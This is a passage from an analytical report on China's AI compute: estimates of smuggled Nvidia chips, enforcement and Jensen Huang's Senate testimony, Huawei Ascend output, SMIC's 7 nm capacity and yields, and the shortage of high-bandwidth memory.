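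Epoch AI's case figures imply a price of about $15,000 to $23,000 per H100e. At that price, if the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers, it would represent about 140,000 to 210,000 H100e, between a fifth and a third of the 660,000. Adding these chips to the Supermicro and Megaspeed totals could count some twice, because some of the same servers may have passed through Malaysia.

Part of the gap may have innocent explanations. China lists imports by country of origin, so when a server made in Malaysia is sold through Hong Kong, China can record it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records it as an export to Hong Kong. The two countries may also classify the same machine differently, and many servers contain no AI chips. Still, the gap is large enough to make the lowest estimates of smuggling harder to believe.

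Searches for individual shipments find much less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It counted only chips that documents named explicitly, so these numbers are good evidence that the trade exists but almost no help in estimating its size.

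### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

By mid-November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to the Department of Justice.

Asian governments have also stepped up their efforts against smuggling. By March 2025, Singapore was investigating whether Dell and Supermicro servers shipped to Malaysia contained banned Nvidia chips (Gao and Hawkins, 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*). Malaysia began requiring permits that year to ship American AI chips out of the country.

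In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 server units worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million) at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that they intercepted another $12.2 million of servers in October. In both cases the paperwork described the servers as ordinary components, which would help explain why Malaysia's export figures are so low. But the two seizures together are worth less than 1% of the gap in the trade data.

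The Megaspeed affair led to further inquiries in November. Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether SpeedMatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, re-exported any of the chips it imported, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Megaspeed announced an audit of its stock, and a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held the usual eight chips, that case would involve about 7,300 chips, more than most cases on Epoch AI's list.

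Banks have also reacted by stopping financing for about half of the planned data centre deals in Malaysia, according to bankers cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). That could reduce the supply of chips for Chinese companies to rent and for smugglers to divert.

Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, and it is hard to tell whether smuggling has since fallen. The arrests probably disrupted some of the largest operations. Dealers' asking prices for H200 servers in mainland China had tripled by October 2026, which could reflect tighter supply or higher demand. Chips were certainly still getting through. Around the beginning of December, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was one it had shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia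 chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Some chips that reach Chinese dealers also leave China again. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted chips to Russia through Hong Kong.

One proposed remedy is location verification, which would let regulators check where a chip is after its sale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that American policymakers increasingly favour it, though its cost and effectiveness are still disputed. If it worked, it would also replace much of the guesswork about detection rates with a count of missing chips.

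### Jensen Huang's testimony

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's AI chips to China. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public acknowledgement of smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

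The senators had called Jensen Huang partly because of an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang of Megaspeed. He testified that he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating the company. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. This supports the reports of an incomplete inventory, but it does not show where the chips went. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) denied having believed that Megaspeed or any of Nvidia's other customers for restricted chips was diverting chips to China.

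According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang said the problem arises after computer makers have bought Nvidia's chips and built them into servers. This fits the Supermicro and Gigabyte cases better than that of Megaspeed, which reportedly bought some of its hardware directly from Nvidia. Nvidia has developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help verify the identity and location of its chips, but Huang warned that some customers and countries may not accept it.

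Huang's written statement settles whether chips are smuggled to China but gives no estimate of how many, so it doesn't narrow the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Nvidia's shipping and inspection records could narrow it. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that the company preserve those records, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

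Huang's private answers may be less useful. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that, by the committees' count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times in an interview with House investigators two days before the hearing. On the day of the Senate hearing, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department began the Megaspeed investigation, if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

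## Processors made by Huawei, SMIC and other Chinese firms

Chips designed in China provide about half of the 1.8 million H100e inside the country, and Huawei's chips account for nearly four-fifths of that half. Huawei is also the largest source of new Chinese compute in the scenario. But many Huawei chips sold up to 2025 contained logic dies from Taiwan, so Huawei's past sales are a poor guide to what Chinese factories can produce.

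### Logic dies from TSMC

Huawei lost legal access to TSMC in 2020 and later got around the ban by ordering through front companies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives a lower estimate of over 2 million. TSMC made the dies in 2023 and 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The official customer was Sophgo, but reverse-engineering showed that the dies matched those in Huawei's 910B. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. It maintains that it followed the rules.

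A stockpile of 2.9 million dies could account for all the Ascend chips Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B has one logic die and a 910C has two, so the 2025 chips needed about 1.46 million dies and the 2024 chips between 0.5 and 0.76 million. If a fifth of the packages fail in assembly, as Epoch AI assumes, the total for both years rises to between 2.5 and 2.8 million dies.

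Sales up to 2025 are therefore compatible with SMIC having made either hardly any Ascend dies or a great many that had no memory to go with them. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei could finish.

A teardown of Huawei's 910C found TSMC logic dies and Korean memory inside the chip, according to Epoch AI. Sales of the 910C are therefore not evidence of Chinese manufacturing capacity, although a few teardowns cannot show what fraction of all 910Cs contain TSMC dies.

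The Council on Foreign Relations suspects that TSMC may have made nearly all of the 910-series dies. It notes that the Ascend 950 has less processing power than its predecessor, the 910C, which is odd for a new generation. Epoch AI points out that Huawei also shrank the logic dies from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm², probably to get a better yield from SMIC. The two explanations are compatible, since moving from stockpiled TSMC dies to SMIC production may have forced Huawei to use smaller dies.

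The 950 is a better test of domestic capacity because its die is a new design and cannot have come from the old stockpile. Both dies in every 950 come from a Chinese factory unless Huawei has found another front company. That is possible. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei was still using shell companies in 2025 to get network switches and server processors from TSMC, which left more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips.

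### Making 7 nm-class chips without EUV machines

A lithography machine can print finer lines with shorter-wavelength light. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, while the best DUV machines use 193 nm light. In a single exposure, a DUV machine can print lines no closer than about 80 nm apart, but the closest wires in a 7 nm process are about 40 nm apart.

SMIC gets around this limit with multipatterning. It prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, coats the wafer again, and prints the missing lines in the gaps. The finest layers can need three or four rounds. TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips with DUV machines, before switching to EUV for later processes. SMIC can do the same with machines such as ASML's NXT:1980, which exporters are still allowed to send to China, including to some SMIC factories, according to Patel and colleagues.

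A layer that needs four exposures instead of one occupies the lithography machine for about four times as long, so the factory needs more machines to finish the same number of wafers. The extra rounds also lower the yield, because each one can add flaws and has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. For example, if each additional step spoils 1% of the dies, 30 such steps spoil 26%.

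SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase transistor density by only about 20%, and TSMC aims to have a 1.6 nm-class process in production by 2028.

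N+3 is still an improvement on SMIC's earlier processes. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 found a higher transistor density than before but a large remaining gap in efficiency (reported in Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

Chinese companies are trying to build their own advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI doubts they will succeed before 2030, which would keep SMIC at the equivalent of 5 nm or worse until then. Huawei's public position is similar. In the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) repeated an earlier statement that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time".

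### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

A simple formula gives the yield when flaws land at random:

yield = exp(−*D* × *A*)

Here *D* is the number of fatal flaws per square centimetre and *A* is the die's area in square centimetres. SMIC does not publish *D*, but Epoch AI's phone-chip example (137 mm², 70% yield) implies a value of −ln(0.7) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26. At that density, the yield would be about 18% for a 665 mm² die and 35% for a 400 mm² die.

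A second advantage of smaller dies is that more of them fit on a wafer. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 mm² or 143 dies of 400 mm², after allowing for the wasted edge. The table combines both effects and adds a lower flaw density for comparison.

| Flaws per cm² | Chip (die size) | Die yield | Working dies per wafer | Chips per wafer (two dies each) | H100e per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
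| 0.26 | 910C (665 mm²) | 18% | 14 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 0.26 | 950 (400 mm²) | 35% | 50 | 25 | 12.6 |
| 0.10 | 910C (665 mm²) | 51% | 41 | 21 | 15.8 |
| 0.10 | 950 (400 mm²) | 67% | 96 | 48 | 24.0 |

Each 950 is weaker than a 910C, but at the higher flaw density the 950 gives Huawei 2.3 times as much compute per wafer. At the lower density, it gives 1.5 times as much. Switching to the 950 therefore made sense for a company that expected poor yields, especially if it expected them to be very poor.

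Actual yields can be higher than this formula predicts because flaws tend to cluster, which leaves more dies intact than random scatter would. A designer can also sometimes switch off the damaged part of a die and sell the rest. Blablová and Rahman cite reports of yields below 50% for SMIC at 7 nm, compared with 90% for TSMC, but these figures are hard to interpret without the die size, since a 50% yield would be poor for a small phone chip but good for the much larger 910C die.

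### SMIC's capacity

Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call the estimate conservative.

SMIC should be able to make enough wafers for Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs in 2026. At a defect density of 0.26, with a fifth of the packages failing in assembly, SMIC would need about 130,000 wafers to make these, less than a fifth of a year's output at 60,000 wafers a month. Any TSMC dies left in the stockpile would reduce the number of wafers needed.

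SMIC also has other customers for these wafers. It uses the same processes to make Huawei's phone chips. One wafer yields about 320 of the 137 mm² phone processors in Epoch AI's example, or 25 Ascend 950s. Patel and colleagues say SMIC gives Ascend dies a fairly small part of its capacity, partly because phone chips make better business sense while yields are low.

*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. The shortage seems to fall on smaller AI companies. A foundry can have enough wafers for its largest customer and still turn away the others, and Huawei's own output depends more on its supply of high-bandwidth memory.

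SMIC's accounts do not show how much 7 nm capacity it has. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company's revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2026 and that its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity. But that percentage covers all of SMIC's production, most of which uses much older processes. Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion. According to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), SMIC's co-chief executive credited demand for AI-related products such as power-management, memory and controller chips, which go into AI servers but are not AI processors.

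China may soon have advanced chip factories besides SMIC's. In August 2026, James called SMIC the country's only 7 nm-class foundry. If that is right, Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, did not yet have a 7 nm line large enough to matter for supply. Huawei is also building factories. Patel and colleagues report that it bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also cite reports that Huawei's factories could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. Those reports look too optimistic, since accounts from 2026 still describe SMIC as Huawei's main supplier.

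### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 (all Chinese AI chips) | |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations | 300,000 to 400,000 | |
| Bloomberg's sources | about 300,000 910Cs | about 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies |
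| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | about 300,000 without more foreign memory |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Some of the disagreement comes from counting dies in one estimate and finished chips in another. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, which relays the Bloomberg report, gives a 2026 target of up to 1.6 million dies. Each chip has two dies, so that is up to 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips is nearly twice as high, although the two original figures look similar, because it corresponds to 3 million dies.

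The official American figure, 200,000, is the lowest. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips that China could make from its own dies, leaving out those that Huawei assembled from dies made by TSMC. It also had a reason to prefer a low number, because that would suggest the export controls are working. Patel and colleagues believe the official figure is far too low. Their own 2025 figure is nearly identical to Epoch AI's, but this isn't strong confirmation, because both depend on similar estimates of Huawei's stock of foreign memory.

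Huawei's own statements allow a rough check. Its Atlas 900 supernode links up to 384 of its 910C chips into one machine. Xu said in September 2025 that Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these supernodes, which would contain up to 115,000 chips. A year later the number of supernodes had passed 1,000, or up to 384,000 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

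Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported the same figure of 1,000, but for the newer Ascend 950 supernodes. That is hard to believe, because the version Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024 chips, and 1,000 machines of that size would contain about as many 950s as Epoch AI expects for the whole of 2026. If the figure refers to 910Cs, it fits an output of several hundred thousand a year, since Huawei also sells the chip in ordinary servers. It doesn't rule out the lower estimates, because the 384,000 chips would have been made over more than one year.

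For 2026, Epoch AI builds up its estimate from the memory available for each type of chip.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Together these chips come to about 880,000 H100e. The number of chips nearly doubles from 2025, but compute grows by only about two-thirds, from 530,000 H100e, because most of the new chips are 950s. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which gives some support for the total number of chips but not for the mix of models. Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeds supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips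 supply* (Shilov, 2026).

These estimates are close to the footnote in AI 2027, partly because two errors in the footnote happened to offset each other. Half of Huawei's 2025 output plus half of its 2026 output is about 1.15 million chips, or 705,000 H100e, compared with the footnote's 2 million chips and 800,000 H100e. AI 2027 overestimated the number of chips by about three-quarters but underestimated the compute per chip, so its total compute was only 13% too high. It did not predict how much of this output would rely on foreign parts.

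### Other Chinese designers

Few of the smaller designers behind the other 200,000 H100e or so in ChinaTalk's count publish how many AI chips they make.

| Designer | AI chips | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | Siyuan series | The most prominent independent rival to Huawei. SMIC makes its chips, and ByteDance is a major customer. |
| Alibaba | T-Head accelerators | Increasing production, partly for its own cloud |
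| Baidu | Kunlun series | Increasing production, partly for its own services |
| Hygon | DCU series | Also makes ordinary server processors |
| Moore Threads | MTT series | Also makes graphics cards. Revenue of 1.51 billion yuan in 2025. |
| MetaX | C600 and others | A specialist in graphics processors |
| Biren | BR100 and successors | Lost access to TSMC after launching a chip that rivalled the H100 |

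Moore Threads more than tripled its sales in 2025, to 1.51 billion yuan, and took in another 738 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *Hard-Tech AI Leaders Post Earnings Beat* (2026). Huawei's 910B cost about 120,000 yuan. Even if all of Moore Threads' 2025 revenue had come from AI chips at that price, it would have sold fewer than 13,000, less than 2% of the higher estimates for Ascend chips that year.

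Biren is a useful case for judging whether Chinese companies lack design skill or factories. Its BR100, from 2022, could perform up to 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations a second, slightly more than the H100. Blablová and Rahman note that the BR100 may briefly have been the fastest AI chip in the world. But Biren had designed it for TSMC's factories, and export controls cut off the company's supply of wafers before it could make the chip in quantity. Biren had no equivalent supplier in China.

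Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba limit Huawei's growth because they compete with it for Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% by 2028, as those companies expand.

### Testing "three years behind"

In AI 2027, the chips China makes in mid-2026 are about three years behind the frontier. One way to test this is to find the Nvidia chips just below and just above each Huawei chip in peak arithmetic speed, and count the years since each came out. The table uses 16-bit speeds for the 910 series, 8-bit speeds for the 950 to the 970, and 4-bit speeds for the 980. Release years up to 2025 are from Blablová and Rahman.

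| Huawei chip | Release | Nvidia chip just below | Nvidia chip just above | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910A | 2019 | V100 (2017) | A100 (2020) | None |
| 910B | 2022 | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | 0 to 2 |
| 910C | 2024 | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | 2 to 4 |
| 950 | 2026 | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | 4 to 6 |
| 960DT | Early 2027 | H100 (2022), about equal | B200 (2024) | 4 to 5 |
| 970 | 2028 | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | 4 to 6 |
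| 980 | 2029 | B300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) | 3 to 4, if Huawei doubles its speed again |

In 2019, Huawei's chip was twice as fast as Nvidia's best. TSMC could still legally make Huawei's chips then, and Huawei fell behind after TSMC had to stop. Since 2022, Huawei has been releasing chips in the range between Nvidia's A100 and H100, while Nvidia has advanced two generations.

A three-year lag was a fair description of the 910C when Huawei began deploying it in large numbers in 2025. By mid-2026, the lag in peak speed was at least four years. The gap in manufacturing is wider still. Huawei was still using a 7 nm-class process in 2026, while Nvidia's last 7 nm AI chip was the A100. Nvidia had moved to a newer process about four years earlier, when it launched the H100.

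Huawei does better on memory bandwidth. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has more than the H100 and half as much as the B200's 8 terabytes a second. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), the 960DT will reach 9.6 terabytes a second. That would exceed the B200 just over two years after the B200 came out. It is unclear whether Huawei can get enough memory of this speed.

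### Huawei's roadmap

In September 2025, Xu promised a new Ascend generation every year, with twice the computing power each time. The 950 would deliver 1 petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second) in 8-bit arithmetic, the 960 would deliver 2 and the 970 would deliver 4. A year later, Huawei brought some of the dates forward. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter. The 970 and 980 should follow in 2028 and 2029, according to ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026).

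The 960PR will also be twice as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as Huawei had indicated, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Huawei's earlier figure for the 960 was 4 petaflops, which suggests about 8 petaflops for the 960PR, the speed Huawei had planned for the 970 in late 2028. Epoch AI had expected the 970 to be the first Ascend chip to come close to the B200. If the 960PR arrives on time with 8 petaflops, it would come close more than a year before the 970 was due and less than three years after the B200 came out.

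The new dates also affect comparisons of the two companies' best chips. Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, nearly 7 times the 950's 2 petaflops. Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027, which matches the 35 petaflops of Nvidia's Rubin divided by the 950's 2. Using the 950 made sense when the 960 was due at the end of 2027. With a 4-petaflop 960DT on sale from the first quarter, the ratio would be about 9, and with an 8-petaflop 960PR it would be between 4 and 5. Huawei has not yet shown that it can ship either chip in quantity.

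Faster chips will raise China's total compute by less than the roadmap suggests. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 with the same N+3 process as the 950, and to gain only about 20% in density with N+4 for the 970. Most of the fourfold increase in compute from the 950 to the 970 must therefore come from putting more silicon in each package. If the design gets no more efficient, the 970 will need about 3.3 times as much logic silicon as the 950, or roughly 2,700 mm² instead of 800. Each wafer would then produce fewer chips and only about 20% more compute in total. Larger packages are also harder to assemble, and each failure wastes more working dies.

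### Stacking logic dies

Huawei plans to get around this limit by stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but two layers can hold up to twice as many in the same footprint. Signals can also take a short vertical path between the layers instead of a long one across the die, which saves time and power.

A factory joins the layers by hybrid bonding, which presses copper pads on one die directly against copper pads on the other. This allows far more connections than the small solder balls that join the layers of an HBM stack. Huawei is starting with phone processors, and folds only the most critical parts of the 2026 Kirin. It reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint and, depending on the chip's settings, either 41% less power or a 13% higher clock speed.

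An AI chip is much harder to stack. A phone processor uses around 10 watts and an Ascend uses hundreds, and the heat from the lower layer has to escape through the upper one. Stacking also lowers yield if a factory bonds whole wafers before cutting them up, because both dies in a stack have to work. At 0.26 flaws per square centimetre, about half of the stacks of 137 mm² phone dies would work, but only 12% of the stacks of 400 mm² Ascend dies. The factory can avoid most of this loss by testing individual dies first and bonding only the good ones, but it then has to place each die very precisely.

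Huawei plans to first use the technique in an Ascend chip in 2030, with the Ascend 990. In 2031 it wants to reach a density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process, at 400 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. Huawei's density figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's for SMIC. Huawei gives 155 million for its unfolded 2025 phone chip, well above Epoch AI's 113 million for SMIC's N+3 process, so it probably counts transistors differently.

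China has some advantages in stacking chip layers. It has a large packaging industry, the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for flash storage, and US export controls do not cover most of the machines needed to join two layers. But Huawei may need three or more layers to reach its 2031 target, and the controls do cover some of the tools for making the vertical connections this would require.

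Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman generation in 2028, two years before Huawei. If Feynman uses two layers of TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process, it would have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. An unstacked Ascend on N+4 would have about 137 million, so the density gap would grow from twofold to nearly fourfold before Huawei's first stacked AI chip arrives.

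## The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

SMIC can probably make enough logic dies for Huawei, but each 910C also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). US rules have barred foreign companies from selling HBM to China since the end of 2024. The 2 million 910Cs in AI 2027's footnote would need 16 million stacks, more than the 13 million or so that Chinese companies had stockpiled. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for all the available logic dies, but about 300,000 with the memory they expected it to have.

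The Chinese government seems to agree that memory is the main problem. In trade talks in 2025, its officials asked Washington to loosen the HBM controls but, according to Patel and colleagues, did not ask for lithography machines or renewed access to TSMC.

### How companies make HBM

To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a manufacturer first prints dies of DRAM, the same basic kind of memory that laptops use, on a silicon wafer. It etches deep vertical holes through the dies and fills them with copper to carry signals and power between layers. It then glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds down the back until the silicon is about 50 micrometres thick, thinner than a sheet of paper. Finally, it cuts the wafer into separate dies, stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die that connects the stack to the processor, and joins the layers with tiny balls of solder. The recent generations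 of HBM, from slowest to fastest, are HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4.

One bad layer can ruin a whole stack, including the good dies in it. If each layer has the same chance *y* of working and joining properly, a stack of *n* layers has a yield of

stack yield = *y*ⁿ

| Chance that a layer succeeds | Yield with 8 layers | Yield with 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |
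| 84% | 25% | 12% |

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, gets a yield of only 20 to 30% on its HBM3E, compared with around 70% at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). If both companies made eight-layer stacks and lost them only during stacking, CXMT would add each layer successfully about 84% of the time and SK Hynix about 96%. Some of the losses surely happen earlier, when CXMT makes the DRAM dies, but a fairly small difference per layer can produce a large difference in finished stacks. Because losses compound with each layer, twelve-layer stacks are much harder for a company with CXMT's yields.

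### Why a processor needs fast memory

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights again. For a single user, this sets a limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

If a model has to read 100 gigabytes of weights for each token, a 950DT, with memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, could generate at most 40 tokens a second. A 950PR, with 1.6 terabytes a second, could generate at most 16. With ordinary server memory, at 0.3 terabytes a second, the same processors could generate only three and would spend most of their time waiting for data. A chip can serve many users with one reading of the weights, which helps a good deal, but it also has to fetch separate stored data for each user's conversation.

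Slow memory matters less for prefill, when a model reads the user's prompt. The chip can process all the words of the prompt together, so it does many calculations with each piece of data it fetches. Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for serving leading models at scale, or for training them with modern reinforcement learning, in which a model writes a lot of text. They may be too pessimistic about serving. Nvidia sells a workstation card with the same memory bandwidth as the 950PR, and Epoch AI suspects that American AI companies use it for prefill.

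### The foreign stockpile

Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stockpiled stacks, according to Patel and colleagues. It had struggled to win orders from Western designers of AI chips and sold to Chinese customers who passed the memory on to Huawei. About 7 million stacks shipped in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline for full compliance on December 31, 2024.

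At eight stacks each, 13 million stacks could equip about 1.6 million 910Cs, or 1.3 million if a fifth of the packages fail in assembly. Epoch AI estimates how much of this was left at the start of 2026 by assuming that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, and subtracting what it had already used. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight:

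(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after assembly losses, assuming Huawei got 80% of the stockpile. If it got 70%, it would have enough for only about 150,000 more, and if it got 90%, about 410,000.

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run short of foreign stacks by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects the last of them to go into chips in 2026. Either way, Huawei can't rely on the stockpile for its 2027 chips.

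### The memory in Huawei's 2026 chips

Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which is possible only because half of them use no HBM. Converting the chip counts to H100e shows how much compute depends on each source of memory.

| Memory | Chip | Units | H100e (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
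| HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

HBM from Chinese factories supports only about 14% of the compute. Foreign HBM supports more than 40%, and most of that comes from a stockpile that Huawei cannot legally refill.

The 950PR's memory is probably similar to LPDDR, a cheaper memory used in phones. In an image said to show the chip, the memory modules are too far from the logic dies to be HBM, and CXMT was already making LPDDR in quantity in early 2026. Huawei calls the memory in its 950 series HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, and has not disclosed who makes either.

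Most of the stockpile consists of 16-gigabyte HBM2E stacks, which Epoch AI assigns to the 910C because they don't meet the 950DT's specifications. The 950DT has room for only four stacks, so even its smaller, 96-gigabyte version needs 24-gigabyte stacks, and it needs HBM3 or better to reach its rated bandwidth. Epoch AI also assumes that HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips in 2026 and raised the total from 280,000 to 430,000.

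Epoch AI also assumes that the 950DTs Huawei ships in 2026 are the 96-gigabyte version, not the 144-gigabyte one. The smaller version probably uses eight-layer stacks instead of twelve-layer ones, which would suit CXMT.

### From CXMT's wafers to finished chips

To forecast how many chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI starts with the number of wafers CXMT uses for HBM. SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work, estimates 5,000 a month in late 2025. It expects 30,000 a month for 2026, 55,000 for 2027 and 100,000 for 2028.

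Epoch AI treats these as the rates that CXMT reaches at the end of each year, and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. The chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 therefore depend on wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT's rate rises steadily through each year, it starts only about 100,000 wafers in that period, whereas multiplying the monthly rate of 30,000 by twelve would give 360,000. The difference is a factor of about 3.6, close to the factor of four by which Epoch AI reports that its two timing assumptions cut the 2026 estimate.

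| Year Huawei finishes the chips | CXMT's HBM wafers per month at year-end | Wafers available for that year's chips (steady growth) | Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | about 100,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | about 385,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | about 725,000 | 65% |

Huawei's share falls as its Chinese competitors expand. Epoch AI also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

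If a memory die covers about 120 mm², this forecast implies that CXMT would turn about 22% of its silicon into usable stacks, which fits the 20 to 30% that Reuters reported. The 240,000 950DTs use four stacks each, so Huawei would need 1.2 million stacks if a fifth of the packages fail. CXMT would have to make about 1.4 million usable stacks for Huawei to get that many, or 14 per wafer. A wafer has room for a little over 500 dies, enough for 65 eight-layer stacks.

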